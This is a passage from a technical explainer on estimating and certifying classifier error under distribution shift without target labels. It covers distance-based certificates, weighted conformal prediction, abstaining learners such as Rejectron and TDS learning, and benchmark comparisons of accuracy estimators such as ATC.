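In their experiment, they made the assumption true by building each image from three random images of the same handwritten digit, taking every third pixel from each. They trained a model on 10,000 of these images, then darkened the edges of the target images by increasing amounts. Using 10,000 unlabelled images, the method estimated the risk accurately across the whole range of distortion. This is good evidence that the algorithm works when the views are independent. They may not be independent in ordinary images, and Steinhardt and Liang call the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their framework. They give the example of the digit 4, which people write in several ways, so its parts are correlated even once the label is known. Their method can allow for such subclasses if the model's outputs distinguish them well enough. They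 left open whether the risk can still be estimated when the views are partly dependent.

Unlabelled data can only partly test independence. Three classifiers give three agreement rates for three unknown accuracies, so most sets of rates are consistent with independence. Four classifiers give six rates, and independence then requires the measured c₁c₂ × c₃c₄ to equal the measured c₁c₃ × c₂c₄. This test can expose two classifiers that are unusually similar. It can't detect a weakness that all four share equally, because every pair then has the same agreement rate. Copies of a bad classifier will pass any test based on their answers alone, since perfect classifiers would also always agree.

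### Certificates for every target within a set distance

Another approach allows any kind of shift but limits its size. The simplest measure of size is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distributions cover inputs together with their labels, "the classifier is wrong" is one of these events. Its probability cannot change by more than the total variation, so

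target error ≤ source error + total variation.

The table applies this bound to the three possible targets from the previous section, where the source error is 20%.

| Target | True error | Total variation, inputs and labels | Bound | Total variation, inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 17.75% | 18% | 38% | 18% |
| Label shift | 26% | 30% | 50% | 18% |
| Classifier always wrong | 100% | 80% | 100% | 18% |

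The bound holds in every row and is exact in the last. Unlike the classical bound, it has no joint error term λ, but computing its distance term requires the missing information. A developer with only unlabelled data sees 18% in all three rows.

Total variation also reaches its maximum of 100% whenever the source and target share no inputs, even if their inputs are very similar. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) therefore use the *Wasserstein distance* instead, which is the smallest average distance the source examples must move to match the target. They add random changes to each image before a model classifies it. The randomly changed versions of two slightly different images are much alike, so the model's average accuracy can change only gradually as the distribution shifts.

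For changes in colour, Kumar and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the colour settings. If the target is at distance r from the source, accuracy falls by at most erf(r/(2√2 σ)), where erf is the error function. This bound is 8 percentage points at a distance of 0.2σ and 38 at a distance of σ. More noise lowers the bound but can make the images harder to classify. The guarantee applies only to the model with the added noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they obtained useful guarantees for changes in colour, hue, brightness and saturation. One version certified an accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size.

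The certificate covers only the kind of change that the developer chose in advance. Kumar and colleagues assume that labels stay the same, and they define an image as infinitely far from the original if the chosen transformation cannot produce it. If a hospital scanner changed the brightness of its images and also blurred them, no brightness certificate would cover them. Kumar and colleagues name weather patterns and facial expressions among the harder cases they leave for future work.

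Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the *Hellinger distance* H, where H² is one minus the sum of √(pq) over all cases, and p and q are the source and target probabilities of each case. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If the source error is ε and the target is within distance ρ, their bound is

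target error ≤ ε + 2(1 − ρ²) √( ρ²(2 − ρ²) ε(1 − ε) ) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2ε),

as long as ρ² is at most 1 − √ε. For a classifier with a source error of 8%, this gives 17% at a distance of 0.1, 29% at 0.2 and 43% at 0.3. The factory floor is at a distance of 0.60 if covariate shift holds, and the bound there is 85%. The true error is 38%, but the bound has to cover the worst target at that distance.

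The formula needs only the source error, so it works for a model of any size. Weber and colleagues calculated certificates with 99% confidence for large image and language models, including what they describe as the first non-vacuous ones for ImageNet, an image dataset with 1,000 classes. They also generated 100,000 random label mixes for CIFAR-10 and a set of Yelp reviews, and the certificates held, with a clear gap between the bounds and the actual errors. In these tests they had the labels, so they could calculate each distance, which a developer with unlabelled data cannot do.

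The certificates were much tighter on an artificial task in which digits from 0 to 4 are green and digits from 5 to 9 are red. The classifier learned to use colour, and the target data contained a growing share of digits with the colours swapped. If the classifier is perfect on the source data and wrong on every swapped digit, its target error and the bound both equal the share of swapped digits. The certificate is tight here because the shift changes the feature the classifier relies on. Ordinary shifts will usually leave a larger gap between the bound and the actual error.

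Developers can also train a model to do well on the worst target within a given distance (*distributionally robust optimisation*). *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) replaces the fixed distance with a penalty of γ for each unit of Wasserstein distance. If the worst loss after subtracting this penalty is L, the loss on any target at distance ρ is at most L + γρ. Calculating L efficiently requires a smooth loss and a large enough penalty, so the method does not certify the classification error directly. When Weber and colleagues compared certificates on a small synthetic problem, this one was looser for larger networks and quickly became vacuous as the shift grew.

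The developer has to supply the distance for all these certificates. Under covariate shift, they need only the distance between the input distributions, which they could in principle estimate from unlabelled data. However, Weber and colleagues describe estimating the Hellinger distance from realistic data as largely an open problem. Under label shift, the developer could calculate the distance from the estimated label weights, but they could also use those weights to calculate the error directly. In the two-input example, the Hellinger certificate gives an error bound of 50%, while the label-shift equations give an error of 26%.

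The distance can sometimes come from engineering knowledge instead. A manufacturer may know how far a camera's colours can drift before the camera is replaced, and a certificate for colour shifts then bounds the model's error on cameras still in use. When the origin of the shift is unknown, the certificate is better suited to comparing models by how far the target distribution could move before the bound exceeds a tolerable error. Unlabelled data can show that a proposed limit on the total variation or Hellinger distance is too small, because the joint distributions of inputs and labels are always at least as far apart as the distributions of inputs alone. Confirming that the limit is large enough requires a further assumption about the labels.

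### Conformal prediction under covariate shift

*Conformal prediction* replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of answers and bounds how often the set misses the correct one. The developer scores each labelled calibration example by how poorly the correct label fits the model's output, for example as one minus the probability the model gave that label. For a target of 90%, the developer chooses a threshold so that about 90% of these scores are at or below it. The set for a new input contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the set contains the correct label with at least 90% probability.

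Tibshirani and colleagues extended this to covariate shift by counting each calibration score in proportion to its importance weight. The new input's correct label is unknown, so the method assigns its weight to an infinitely bad score. Suppose the command recogniser has 100 calibration recordings, whose weights add up to about 100. A noisy recording from the factory has a weight of 16, which is 14% of the new total of 116. Since this is more than the permitted 10%, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every command. With 2,000 calibration recordings, the share falls to 0.8% and the sets can be informative. If the weights are correct, too little relevant data can make the sets uninformative, but they still contain the correct command at least 90% of the time.

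They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, using intervals instead of sets because the outcome is a number. They created a covariate shift by resampling the data and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. Ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 82.2% of the time, short of the 90% target. Weighting raised this to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. The results varied more between repetitions than they did without shift, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size. There were only five input features, and the resampling guaranteed that covariate shift held, so estimating the weights was much easier than it would be for images.

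The 90% in this guarantee is an average over both calibration samples and new inputs, so an unlucky calibration sample can give worse coverage for as long as the developer uses it. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee instead limits the miss rate to at most 10% with high confidence over the choice of calibration sample. Park and colleagues obtain one by rejection sampling. When they have only a range for each weight, they assume the worst case, using the top of the range for examples that the set misses and the bottom for the others.

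They tested this on DomainNet, which has images of 345 classes in six styles, and on ImageNet with 13 kinds of artificial corruption. The target miss rate was 10%. Each cell gives the average miss rate and the average number of labels in a set.

| Target | Ignoring the shift | Weighted conformal | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (345 classes) | 14.2%, 13 labels | 11.6%, 19 labels | 7.8%, 40 labels |
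| Infographics (345 classes) | 36.3%, 36 labels | 11.4%, 165 labels | 7.8%, 216 labels |
| Corrupted ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 12.7%, 9 labels | 11.1%, 67 labels | 6.1%, 36 labels |

Weighted conformal prediction removed most of the excess misses on infographics, but its miss rate stayed slightly above 10% on all three targets because the method uses estimated weights as if they were exact. A cruder correction, which divides the permitted miss rate by the largest weight, returned all 345 labels for every infographic.

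The infographics also show how a bound on misses differs from a bound on error. The classifier's single best answer was wrong on 71% of them, while the sets missed the correct label on only 7.8% because they contained well over half of all the labels. Someone who read the 10% target as an error bound would underestimate the classifier's error rate by about 61 points.

If the sets are small, the developer can use their miss rate to bound the classifier's error. Suppose a set always includes the classifier's best answer unless it is empty. Whenever that answer is wrong, the set either misses the correct label or contains more than one label. The error is therefore at most the miss rate plus the share of sets with more than one label, and the developer can count that share without target labels. If the miss rate is 10% and 15% of the sets have more than one label, the error is at most 25%. This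 bound would be of little use for the infographics, where the average set has 216 labels.

Having to estimate the weights also limits what can be guaranteed. Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, proved that no useful method can give a PAC guarantee for every unknown covariate shift with a finite sample. If the permitted miss rate is 10% and the permitted chance of failure is 5%, a method with such a guarantee must produce sets that include almost any given outcome, however implausible, with a probability of at least 85%. Park and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the source and target distributions are smooth enough to put reliable ranges on the weights. Qiu and colleagues instead accept a guarantee that becomes exact only as the sample grows. Their method reached its intended coverage in a study of HIV risk in South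 Africa, with urban and rural communities as the source and communities on the edges of towns as the target.

More recent work relaxes the assumptions about the shift. Standard weighted conformal prediction assumes that the target distribution does not depend on the training data. That assumption fails when a system uses what it has learned to choose its next inputs. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the weighting to such feedback, including over several steps. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) addresses shifts in which both p(y|x) and the input distribution change.

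Weighted conformal prediction, like importance weighting, assumes that p(y|x) is unchanged, and unlabelled target data cannot verify this. They can show that the weights are poor or that the sets have become very large, but a change in p(y|x) can push the miss rate above 10% without changing the size of any set. Other conformal methods adjust the threshold as correct labels arrive, so they do not need to assume covariate shift, but they do need labelled target data.

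## Theory: learners that certify low error or refuse

The methods so far estimate or limit how much the target inputs differ from the source inputs. A learner that can refuse to answer needs no such limit, because it answers only where the training data determine the label. However, the developer usually has to assume that a single rule from a known class gives the correct labels on both distributions.

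### A threshold on a line

Suppose each input is a number, labeled negative below some threshold and positive above it. In the training data, the largest input labeled negative is 3 and the smallest labeled positive is 5. Every threshold that fits the data, including the true one, must lie between 3 and 5. These thresholds can disagree only about inputs in that gap, which theorists call the *disagreement region*.

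If 12% of the target inputs fall in the gap, any threshold that fits the training data is wrong on at most 12% of the target. A rule that abstains in the gap is never wrong. Both guarantees hold even if most of the target inputs are near 1,000, where there are no training examples and importance weights would be infinite.

They fail if the target labels do not follow a threshold. Suppose the input is the dose of a drug and the label is whether the patient improves. No training patient took more than 8, but 30% of the target patients take more than 9, which is enough to harm them. Every threshold that fits the training data predicts that these patients will improve. Unlabelled target data cannot show that this prediction is wrong, so the calculated bound is still 12%, but the abstaining rule is wrong on 30% of the target and an ordinary threshold could be wrong on up to 42%.

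### "Knows what it knows" learning

Li, Littman and Walsh introduced "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning in 2008. Inputs arrive one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose. For each input, the learner must either give an accurate answer or reply "don't know", in which case it then receives the correct label. The number of "don't know" replies must stay below a fixed limit, however long the sequence is.

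If there are finitely many possible rules, the learner can keep every rule that fits the labels so far, answer when they all agree, and otherwise say "don't know". Each "don't know" eliminates at least one rule, so with 100 rules the learner says it at most 99 times and makes no mistakes. If the rules are thresholds at 100 positions, an adversary can force all 99 by going through the positions in order.

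If the threshold can be any real number, no limit exists, because the adversary can always pick another input inside the remaining gap. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) points out that even intervals on a line are impossible to learn in this setting. It also cites Kivinen's 1990 result that a learner allowed no errors and few refusals needs exponentially many examples to learn rectangles, even when the inputs are uniform and there is no shift.

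Allowing a few mistakes lets the learner abstain less often. With 100 rules, the learner could abstain only when at least 10 of the remaining rules disagree with the majority, and otherwise answer with the majority. Each abstention then eliminates at least 10 rules, and a mistake leaves at most 9. If the learner abstains on every disagreement after its first mistake, it makes at most one mistake and gives fewer than 20 "don't know" replies. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) credits Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum with showing that a few mistakes can also reduce abstentions for some infinite classes.

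Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues want a guarantee that a safety-critical system will make no significant mistakes after some period. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, they cite KWIK as a precedent for this guarantee, but object that related methods usually assume either a very simple class of rules or test examples from a distribution the learner could sample during training. KWIK also needs someone to supply the correct label after each "don't know", as does an agent that asks for help when uncertain.

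### Unanimous prediction

Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, removed the need for labels after training. Their system answers a new input only if every rule in its class that fits the training data gives the same output. If the class contains the true rule, that rule is among those that agree, so the answer is correct. No other method can safely answer more inputs with the same class and data, because on every remaining input at least two of the fitting rules give different outputs, and either could be true.

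They applied this to translating English questions into database queries, assuming that each word adds a fixed set of terms to the query. Suppose the training data contain "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". Subtracting the words of the first phrase from the second and adding the third leaves "area of Ohio", and the same arithmetic on the queries gives its translation. The system can do this without determining whether "area" or "of" contributes the term for area, because every mapping that fits the three examples gives the same total.

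There can be infinitely many such mappings, but the system only has to compare two that it picks at random in a suitable way. If the mappings don't all agree on an input, these two disagree with probability 1.

Khani and colleagues tested the method on GeoQuery, a dataset of questions about US geography, using 600 questions for training and 280 for testing. The system made no mistakes and recovered the full query for 59% of the test questions. The best earlier system had 91.1% precision and recall, so it answered many more questions but got some wrong. The result is encouraging because the system made no mistakes even though real questions broke the modelling assumptions. However, it answered only about 165 questions, and by Langford's formula, making no mistakes on that many is consistent with a true error rate of up to 1.8%, at 95% confidence. The team also replaced place names with their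 types, merged two query terms and discarded training examples that did not fit the model.

A separate test on artificial data used input distributions chosen to favour a conventional method in one case and hurt it in the other. The unanimous system kept its 100% precision in both cases, and only the share of inputs it answered changed.

Unanimity protects the user only if the class contains the true rule. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about a network trained to distinguish Soviet from American tanks. All the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network learned to detect brightness. If the class included both a brightness rule and a rule based on the tank's shape, a system that requires unanimity would refuse to classify a Soviet tank under cloud. If the class included only brightness rules, the system would classify the tank as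 American.

### Abstaining on single target inputs

A learner that requires unanimity may refuse almost everything. Suppose the positive inputs form an unknown interval on a line and every training example is negative. The interval could lie between any two neighbouring training inputs, so the learner refuses every input it has not seen. Goldwasser and colleagues instead permit a small error rate and use the unlabelled target inputs to decide where to refuse. Their learner predicts "negative" in a gap that contains few target inputs and refuses in a gap that contains many. Goldwasser and colleagues compare the inputs in a crowded gap to lung scans from a new disease, which might look normal individually but suspicious as a group.

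Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled source data.
2. Search the class for another classifier that agrees with h on every training example and disagrees with it on as many of the accepted target inputs as possible.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the target, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

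In the threshold example, let h use a threshold of 4, with 7% of the target inputs between 3 and 4 and 5% between 4 and 5. If ε is 6%, the algorithm finds a threshold near 3 and rejects the inputs between that threshold and 4. After that, no other threshold that fits disagrees with h on more than 5% of the target, so the algorithm stops.

The error on the target sample is then at most ε, because the true rule is one of the classifiers in the search. If h were wrong on accepted inputs that made up more than ε of the target sample, the true rule would disagree with h on all of them, and the algorithm would have continued. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it will rarely reject new inputs from the source.

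Goldwasser and colleagues call this *PQ learning*, after the source distribution P and the target distribution Q. With n labelled source examples and n unlabelled target inputs, Rejectron answers wrongly on at most 2ε* of the target and refuses at most ε* of the source, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε* = √( 8d ln(2n) / n ) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

and d is the VC dimension of the class, which is 1 for thresholds. With 10,000 examples of each kind and 95% confidence, the learner is wrong on at most 19% of the target and refuses at most 9% of the source. With a million of each, the figures are about 2% and 1%.

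The guarantee limits refusals on the source because no method can limit them on every target. If the target inputs are completely unfamiliar, the learner may have to refuse them all. The share it refuses on the target is at most the share it refuses on the source plus the total variation distance between the two input distributions. A developer who wants an ordinary error bound for h can add the share refused on the target to 2ε*.

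Without distribution shift, halving the error takes roughly twice as many labels, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that PQ learning takes roughly four times as many for some classes. Noisy labels cause a more serious problem. They showed that if the best available rule has an error of up to η on both distributions, no learner can guarantee that both its target error and its refusal rate on source data are below √(η/8), which is 10% when η is 8%.

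To test the idea, they trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lowercase letters and tested them on two target datasets. Half the images in the first were capitals, and half the images in the second were nearly identical copies of eight images that the classifier had got wrong. One system they tested was SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from source data when to abstain. An adversary can defeat any such system by repeating a single mistake on which it fails to abstain. SelectiveNet's error rate was 0.81% on the target with capitals and 76.78% on the target with copies.

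Goldwasser and colleagues instead trained a second classifier to distinguish source images from target images, and rejected the images that looked most like target images. With a suitable cut-off, this gave low error on both targets and few refusals on the source. But this simplified version of their method lacked the guarantee, and a developer without target labels could not tell which cut-offs give low error.

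Later work examined how long PQ learning takes. Rejectron relies on a subroutine that can be very slow, because it must find the classifier with the fewest errors on any labelled dataset. Kalai and Kanade showed in 2021 that PQ learning is equivalent to a problem that researchers believe is intractable even for simple rules such as "A and B and not C". *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives positive results for PQ learning, including a version for noisy labels. Stavropoulos explains that such results require well-behaved source inputs but put no restrictions on the target inputs.

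### Testable learning with distribution shift

A learner can also accept or refuse the whole target distribution at once. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a learner, known as a TDS learner, that receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. The source inputs come from a known distribution, such as a Gaussian, and the developer chooses an error level ε and a chance of failure δ. The learner either rejects or accepts and outputs a classifier. It has to meet two conditions:

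- **Soundness:** with probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, its classifier's target error is at most ε. This has to hold for every possible distribution of target inputs.
- **Completeness:** if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

A learner that always rejected would be sound but useless, and the completeness condition excludes it. But the condition is weak, because it still allows a learner to reject after any shift, even a small or harmless one.

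Soundness limits the probability that the learner both accepts and has high error, but not the probability that its error is high given that it accepts. For example, if δ is 5% and the learner accepts in only 4% of repetitions on some difficult target, its error could be high every time it accepts without violating soundness.

These conditions assume that some rule in the class gives every label correctly. If none does, acceptance guarantees only that the target error is at most O(λ) + ε, a fixed multiple of λ plus ε, where λ is the joint error from the classical bound. Klivans and colleagues proved that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. Since λ depends on target labels, a developer who sees "accept" does not know how large an error the guarantee allows.

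### How the test works for halfspaces

The main results concern *halfspaces*, which divide the inputs with a flat boundary, such as a straight line in a plane. If the boundary passes through the centre of the data, the source labels determine its direction to within a small angle. The halfspaces that fit those labels then disagree only in a thin wedge. The learner counts the target inputs in the wedge and accepts if there are few enough.

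This fails if the boundary may be far from the centre. In 100 dimensions, a boundary 10 standard deviations away cuts off fewer than one Gaussian input in 10²², so all the training labels will be the same. Identical labels don't reveal the boundary's direction, so the disagreement region contains every input at least 10 standard deviations from the centre. About half of all source inputs are that far out, because a typical Gaussian input in 100 dimensions is about 10 standard deviations from the centre.

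Klivans and colleagues handle this case with *moment matching*. The learner averages products of a few coordinates over the target inputs and checks whether these averages are close to their Gaussian values. If the averages are close, few target inputs can lie far out in any one direction, so giving every input the common label produces few errors. Otherwise, the learner rejects.

The table gives the running times for Gaussian source inputs in d dimensions.

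| Boundary | Labels | Running time | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the centre | May be noisy | Polynomial in d/ε | Multiplies the time by a constant |
| Anywhere | Follow a halfspace exactly | d^O(log 1/ε) | Multiplies the time by a power of d |
| Anywhere | May be noisy | d^Õ(1/ε²) | Raises the time to about the fourth power |

Klivans and colleagues report that no efficient algorithm was known even for these basic cases without strong assumptions about the target. But a polynomial number of inputs can still be very large. Their theorem for noisy labels and boundaries through the centre requires a constant times d⁴/(ε²δ) target inputs. With 100 dimensions (d), an error level of 10% (ε) and a failure chance of 5% (δ), that is 200 billion times the constant. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover smaller samples.

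Certifying a classifier can also be much harder than learning one. When the positive inputs form a convex set (a region without dents or holes), ordinary learning takes about 2^√d time for a fixed error level, while any TDS learner needs time exponential in d. A TDS learner has no target labels to check its classifier against.

### Shift multiaccuracy

The usual guarantee for noisy labels adds a second error term to λ. In the version that Stavropoulos starts from, if the learner accepts, its target error is at most λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest source error of any classifier in the class. Without any shift, λ is twice opt, so if opt is 8%, the bound is 24% plus ε, compared with 8% plus ε for an ordinary learner.

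His alternative criterion, *shift multiaccuracy error*, compares a classifier h with every classifier f in the class F:

SMAE(h) is the largest value, over all f in F, of the share of target inputs on which h and f disagree, minus the source error of f.

If this number is small, then for every f, h disagrees with f on the target at most slightly more often than f is wrong on the source. Calculating it requires source labels and target inputs, but no target labels.

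The proof starts like that of the classical bound: the target error of h is at most the target error of f*, the classifier with the smallest joint error, plus the rate at which the two disagree on the target. By the definition of SMAE, that rate is at most the source error of f* plus SMAE(h). The two errors of f* make up λ, so

target error of h ≤ SMAE(h) + λ.

A learner that accepts only when SMAE(h) is at most ε therefore guarantees error of at most λ + ε. This bound drops the opt term but still includes λ, which can't be observed. In the example without shift, the guarantee falls from 24% to 16%, plus ε in each case.

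In the earlier two-input example, the original classifier answers 0 on a and 1 on b, and its SMAE is 20%. A randomised classifier that answers 1 with probability 14% on a and 76% on b has an SMAE of zero. The table compares the two classifiers on the three possible targets.

| Target | Original: bound | Original: true error | Randomised: bound | Randomised: true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 57.75% | 17.75% | 37.75% | 31.25% |
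| Label shift | 66% | 26% | 46% | 38% |
| Original always wrong | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |

The randomised classifier's bound is lower in every row, but it makes more errors under the two ordinary shifts. Stavropoulos proves that SMAE equals the largest amount by which the target error can exceed λ under any labelling of the target. Minimising SMAE therefore protects against the worst labelling but reduces accuracy on milder ones. Someone who expects an ordinary shift could be better off with the original classifier, despite its looser bound.

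Learning under the new criterion also has a lower bound on computing time. Without shift, a learner that meets the criterion can be converted into an ordinary learner for noisy labels, so known hardness results for ordinary learning apply. For halfspaces with Gaussian source inputs, *statistical query* algorithms need at least d^Ω(1/ε) time, so halving ε roughly squares the minimum. These algorithms use only approximate averages over the data, as many common methods do. The best known algorithm takes d^Õ(1/ε²) time, and the time needed is somewhere between the two.

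### Neural networks and natural data

Klivans and colleagues, and also Stavropoulos, support their methods with proofs rather than experiments. The implementations on real data, such as the GeoQuery system and the simplified letter classifier, come from the work on abstention. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) names Rejectron as its main motivation, but its test provides evidence of a harmful shift rather than a bound on the error.

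The efficient TDS learners need source inputs whose distribution has a known mathematical form, such as a Gaussian, which photographs and recordings lack. The theory has started to cover neural networks, though it is still far from certifying a large network on natural images. Stavropoulos cites a 2025 paper by Chandrasekaran and colleagues on efficient certificates for learning neural networks.

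Large networks pose a further difficulty because they are so flexible. If a network can fit all its training labels and still give either answer on almost any new input, the disagreement region covers nearly all inputs, and a unanimous learner refuses nearly all of them. Rejectron would be less strict, but for a class with a VC dimension of one million, guaranteeing a target error of at most 10% takes 83 billion labeled examples, the same number that the classical bound's margin requires without labels.

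A developer could reduce refusals by searching only for simple alternatives to the trained network or by stopping the search early. But Rejectron's proof requires a complete search of a class that contains the true rule. If the search misses a classifier that fits the training data and disagrees with the network on many target inputs, the algorithm stops too soon and accepts inputs it should have rejected.

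## Benchmark experiments: predicting accuracy without labels

Most practical methods produce a point estimate of the target accuracy, with no guarantee. Researchers judge them by how close the estimates come to the true accuracy on benchmark data.

The experiments usually follow the same design. Researchers take a trained classifier and many shifted datasets, and hide their labels. An estimator predicts the classifier's accuracy on each dataset from the unlabelled inputs and often from labelled validation examples from the source. The researchers then use the hidden labels to calculate the true accuracies.

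Benchmark experiments usually report the *mean absolute estimation error*, or average miss, which is the average distance between predicted and true accuracy. If an estimator predicts accuracies of 80% and 60% on two datasets, and the true figures are 83% and 53%, it misses by 3 and 7 points, so its average miss is 5 points.

### Estimators based on confidence

*Average confidence* estimates a model's accuracy as its mean confidence on the target inputs. It therefore relies on calibration, and Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that calibration degrades under distribution shift.

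*Difference of confidence* estimates accuracy on the target by subtracting the drop in mean confidence between source and target from the accuracy on the source. If the model is overconfident by 5 points on both, the errors cancel. If it is more overconfident on the target, the estimate is too high by the difference.

*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, counts examples instead of averaging their confidence:

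1. Measure the classifier's error on labelled validation examples from the source.
2. Find the confidence threshold that puts the same share of validation examples below it. If the error is 20%, then 20% of the examples should fall below the threshold.
3. Count the share of unlabelled target examples below the same threshold. This share is the estimated target error.

The table shows an invented classifier's confidence on ten source examples, two of which it gets wrong, and on ten target examples with hidden labels.

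| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.84 (wrong) | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 (wrong) |
| Target | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

The source error is 20%, so the threshold is set at 0.65, which leaves two source examples below it. Four target examples are below 0.65, so ATC estimates a target error of 40%. The mean confidence is 0.82 on the source and 0.72 on the target, so average confidence estimates a target error of 28%, and difference of confidence estimates 30%.

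ATC's estimate is exactly right when the number of target answers below the threshold equals the number of mistakes, as it does on the source. The answers below the threshold don't have to be the wrong ones. On the source, one mistake is above it and one correct answer is below it. Here, ATC is exactly right if the classifier made four mistakes on the target, wherever they are. But the classifier could also be wrong on seven of the ten, including its three most confident answers, with no change in the ten confidences or any of the three estimates.

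Garg and colleagues proved that ATC is correct for one simple family of shifts. Their classifier uses a reliable feature and a misleading one, as an animal classifier might use the animal's shape and the background. All its mistakes, and all its answers below the threshold, come from examples where the misleading feature points to the wrong label. If these examples become three times as common, the mistakes and the answers below the threshold both triple, so the estimate stays correct. If the reliable feature changes too, for example by covering a narrower range of values, ATC can overestimate the accuracy.

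ATC can also use scores other than the highest probability, such as *negative entropy*, which reflects how the model spreads its probability over all the labels. *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (Maaz, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) showed that the estimate depends only on the order in which a score ranks the examples. With two classes, six common scores rank the examples identically and so give the same estimate. With more classes, the choice of score typically changed the result by tenths of a point.

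### Estimators based on disagreement

Jiang and colleagues proposed another approach in 2021. They train the same network twice on the same data, with different random choices, and estimate the error as the rate at which the two versions disagree on the target data.

The estimate is correct only if the two networks share the right proportion of their mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on 20% of the target inputs. If they make the same mistake on 10% and each is wrong alone on another 10%, they disagree on 20%, which matches the error. If they make the same mistake on 15% and each is wrong alone on another 5%, they disagree on only 10%, half the true error. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that the two networks may make the same mistakes under shift because they have the same data,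 architecture and training procedure.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compares agreement across many networks instead of treating disagreement as a direct estimate of error. The researchers plotted how often each pair of networks agreed on the source data against how often it agreed on the target data. On many benchmarks the points lay close to a straight line, and plotting source accuracy against target accuracy gave a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. A developer can therefore fit the line to agreement, which needs no labels, and use it to predict target accuracy from source accuracy.

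For example, suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of source inputs and 75% of target inputs, and another pair agrees on 80% and 55%. On the line through these two results, target agreement falls 2 percentage points for every percentage point that source agreement falls. By the same line, a network with a source accuracy of 85% should have a target accuracy of about 65%.

The developer can check without labels whether the agreement points lie on a line, and distrust the method if they don't. This check is useful but tests only half of the assumption, because the developer needs target labels to tell whether accuracy follows the same line. The researchers found the pattern in a wide range of neural networks but did not claim that it was universal.

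### Regression on labelled shifts

A developer can also use labelled datasets to learn how much a given shift lowers accuracy. Deng and Zheng proposed such a method in 2021. As Maaz and colleagues describe it, the method measures the *Fréchet distance* between the features that a network computes for two datasets. This distance compares the features' means and how the features vary together. The developer collects labelled shifted datasets and measures each one's distance from the source data and the network's true accuracy on it. A regression fitted to these measurements then predicts accuracy on new, unlabelled data from its distance. The labelled datasets can be altered copies of source images, since blurring a photograph of a cat does not change its label.

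The relationship between distance and accuracy has to hold for the new shift. Garg and colleagues tested this on BREEDS, a benchmark that groups ImageNet categories into broader classes. Its target images can come from subgroups absent from the training data. For example, a network might learn "dog" from terriers and then have to classify poodles.

Researchers fitted a regression on shifts within familiar subgroups, using difference of confidence instead of a feature distance. On unseen subgroups in Living-17, one of the BREEDS datasets, this reduced the average error from 24.41 to 13.26 points. ATC had an error of 10.22 points without using labelled target data. The labelled shifts helped, but because they involved only familiar subgroups, they did not make the regression reliable on unseen ones.

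### The 2022 comparison

Garg and colleagues compared four of these estimators on images and text, after first applying temperature scaling on the source data. The table shows some of their results as the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. The ATC results are for its negative-entropy version. "Natural" ImageNet shifts come from differences in how people collected the photographs, and "synthetic" ones come from added effects such as noise or blur.

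| Target data | Average confidence | Difference of confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural | 6.02 | 5.76 | 6.23 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, synthetic | 8.51 | 7.90 | 6.32 | 4.89 |
| Satellite images | 12.84 | 4.45 | 5.74 | 2.72 |
| Product reviews | 2.38 | 2.28 | 17.87 | 1.59 |
| Online comments | 11.03 | 10.99 | 16.65 | 7.14 |
| Nonliving-26, familiar subgroups | 16.14 | 15.58 | 16.63 | 10.26 |
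| Nonliving-26, unseen subgroups | 29.87 | 29.31 | 29.56 | 18.26 |

ATC's estimates were the closest on average in every row. On natural ImageNet shifts, they were accurate enough for most practical purposes. On Nonliving-26, a set of 26 object classes from BREEDS, they were off by 18.26 points when the subgroups were new. This is likely because networks can be confidently wrong about things they have never seen, and counting low-confidence answers does not reveal such mistakes.

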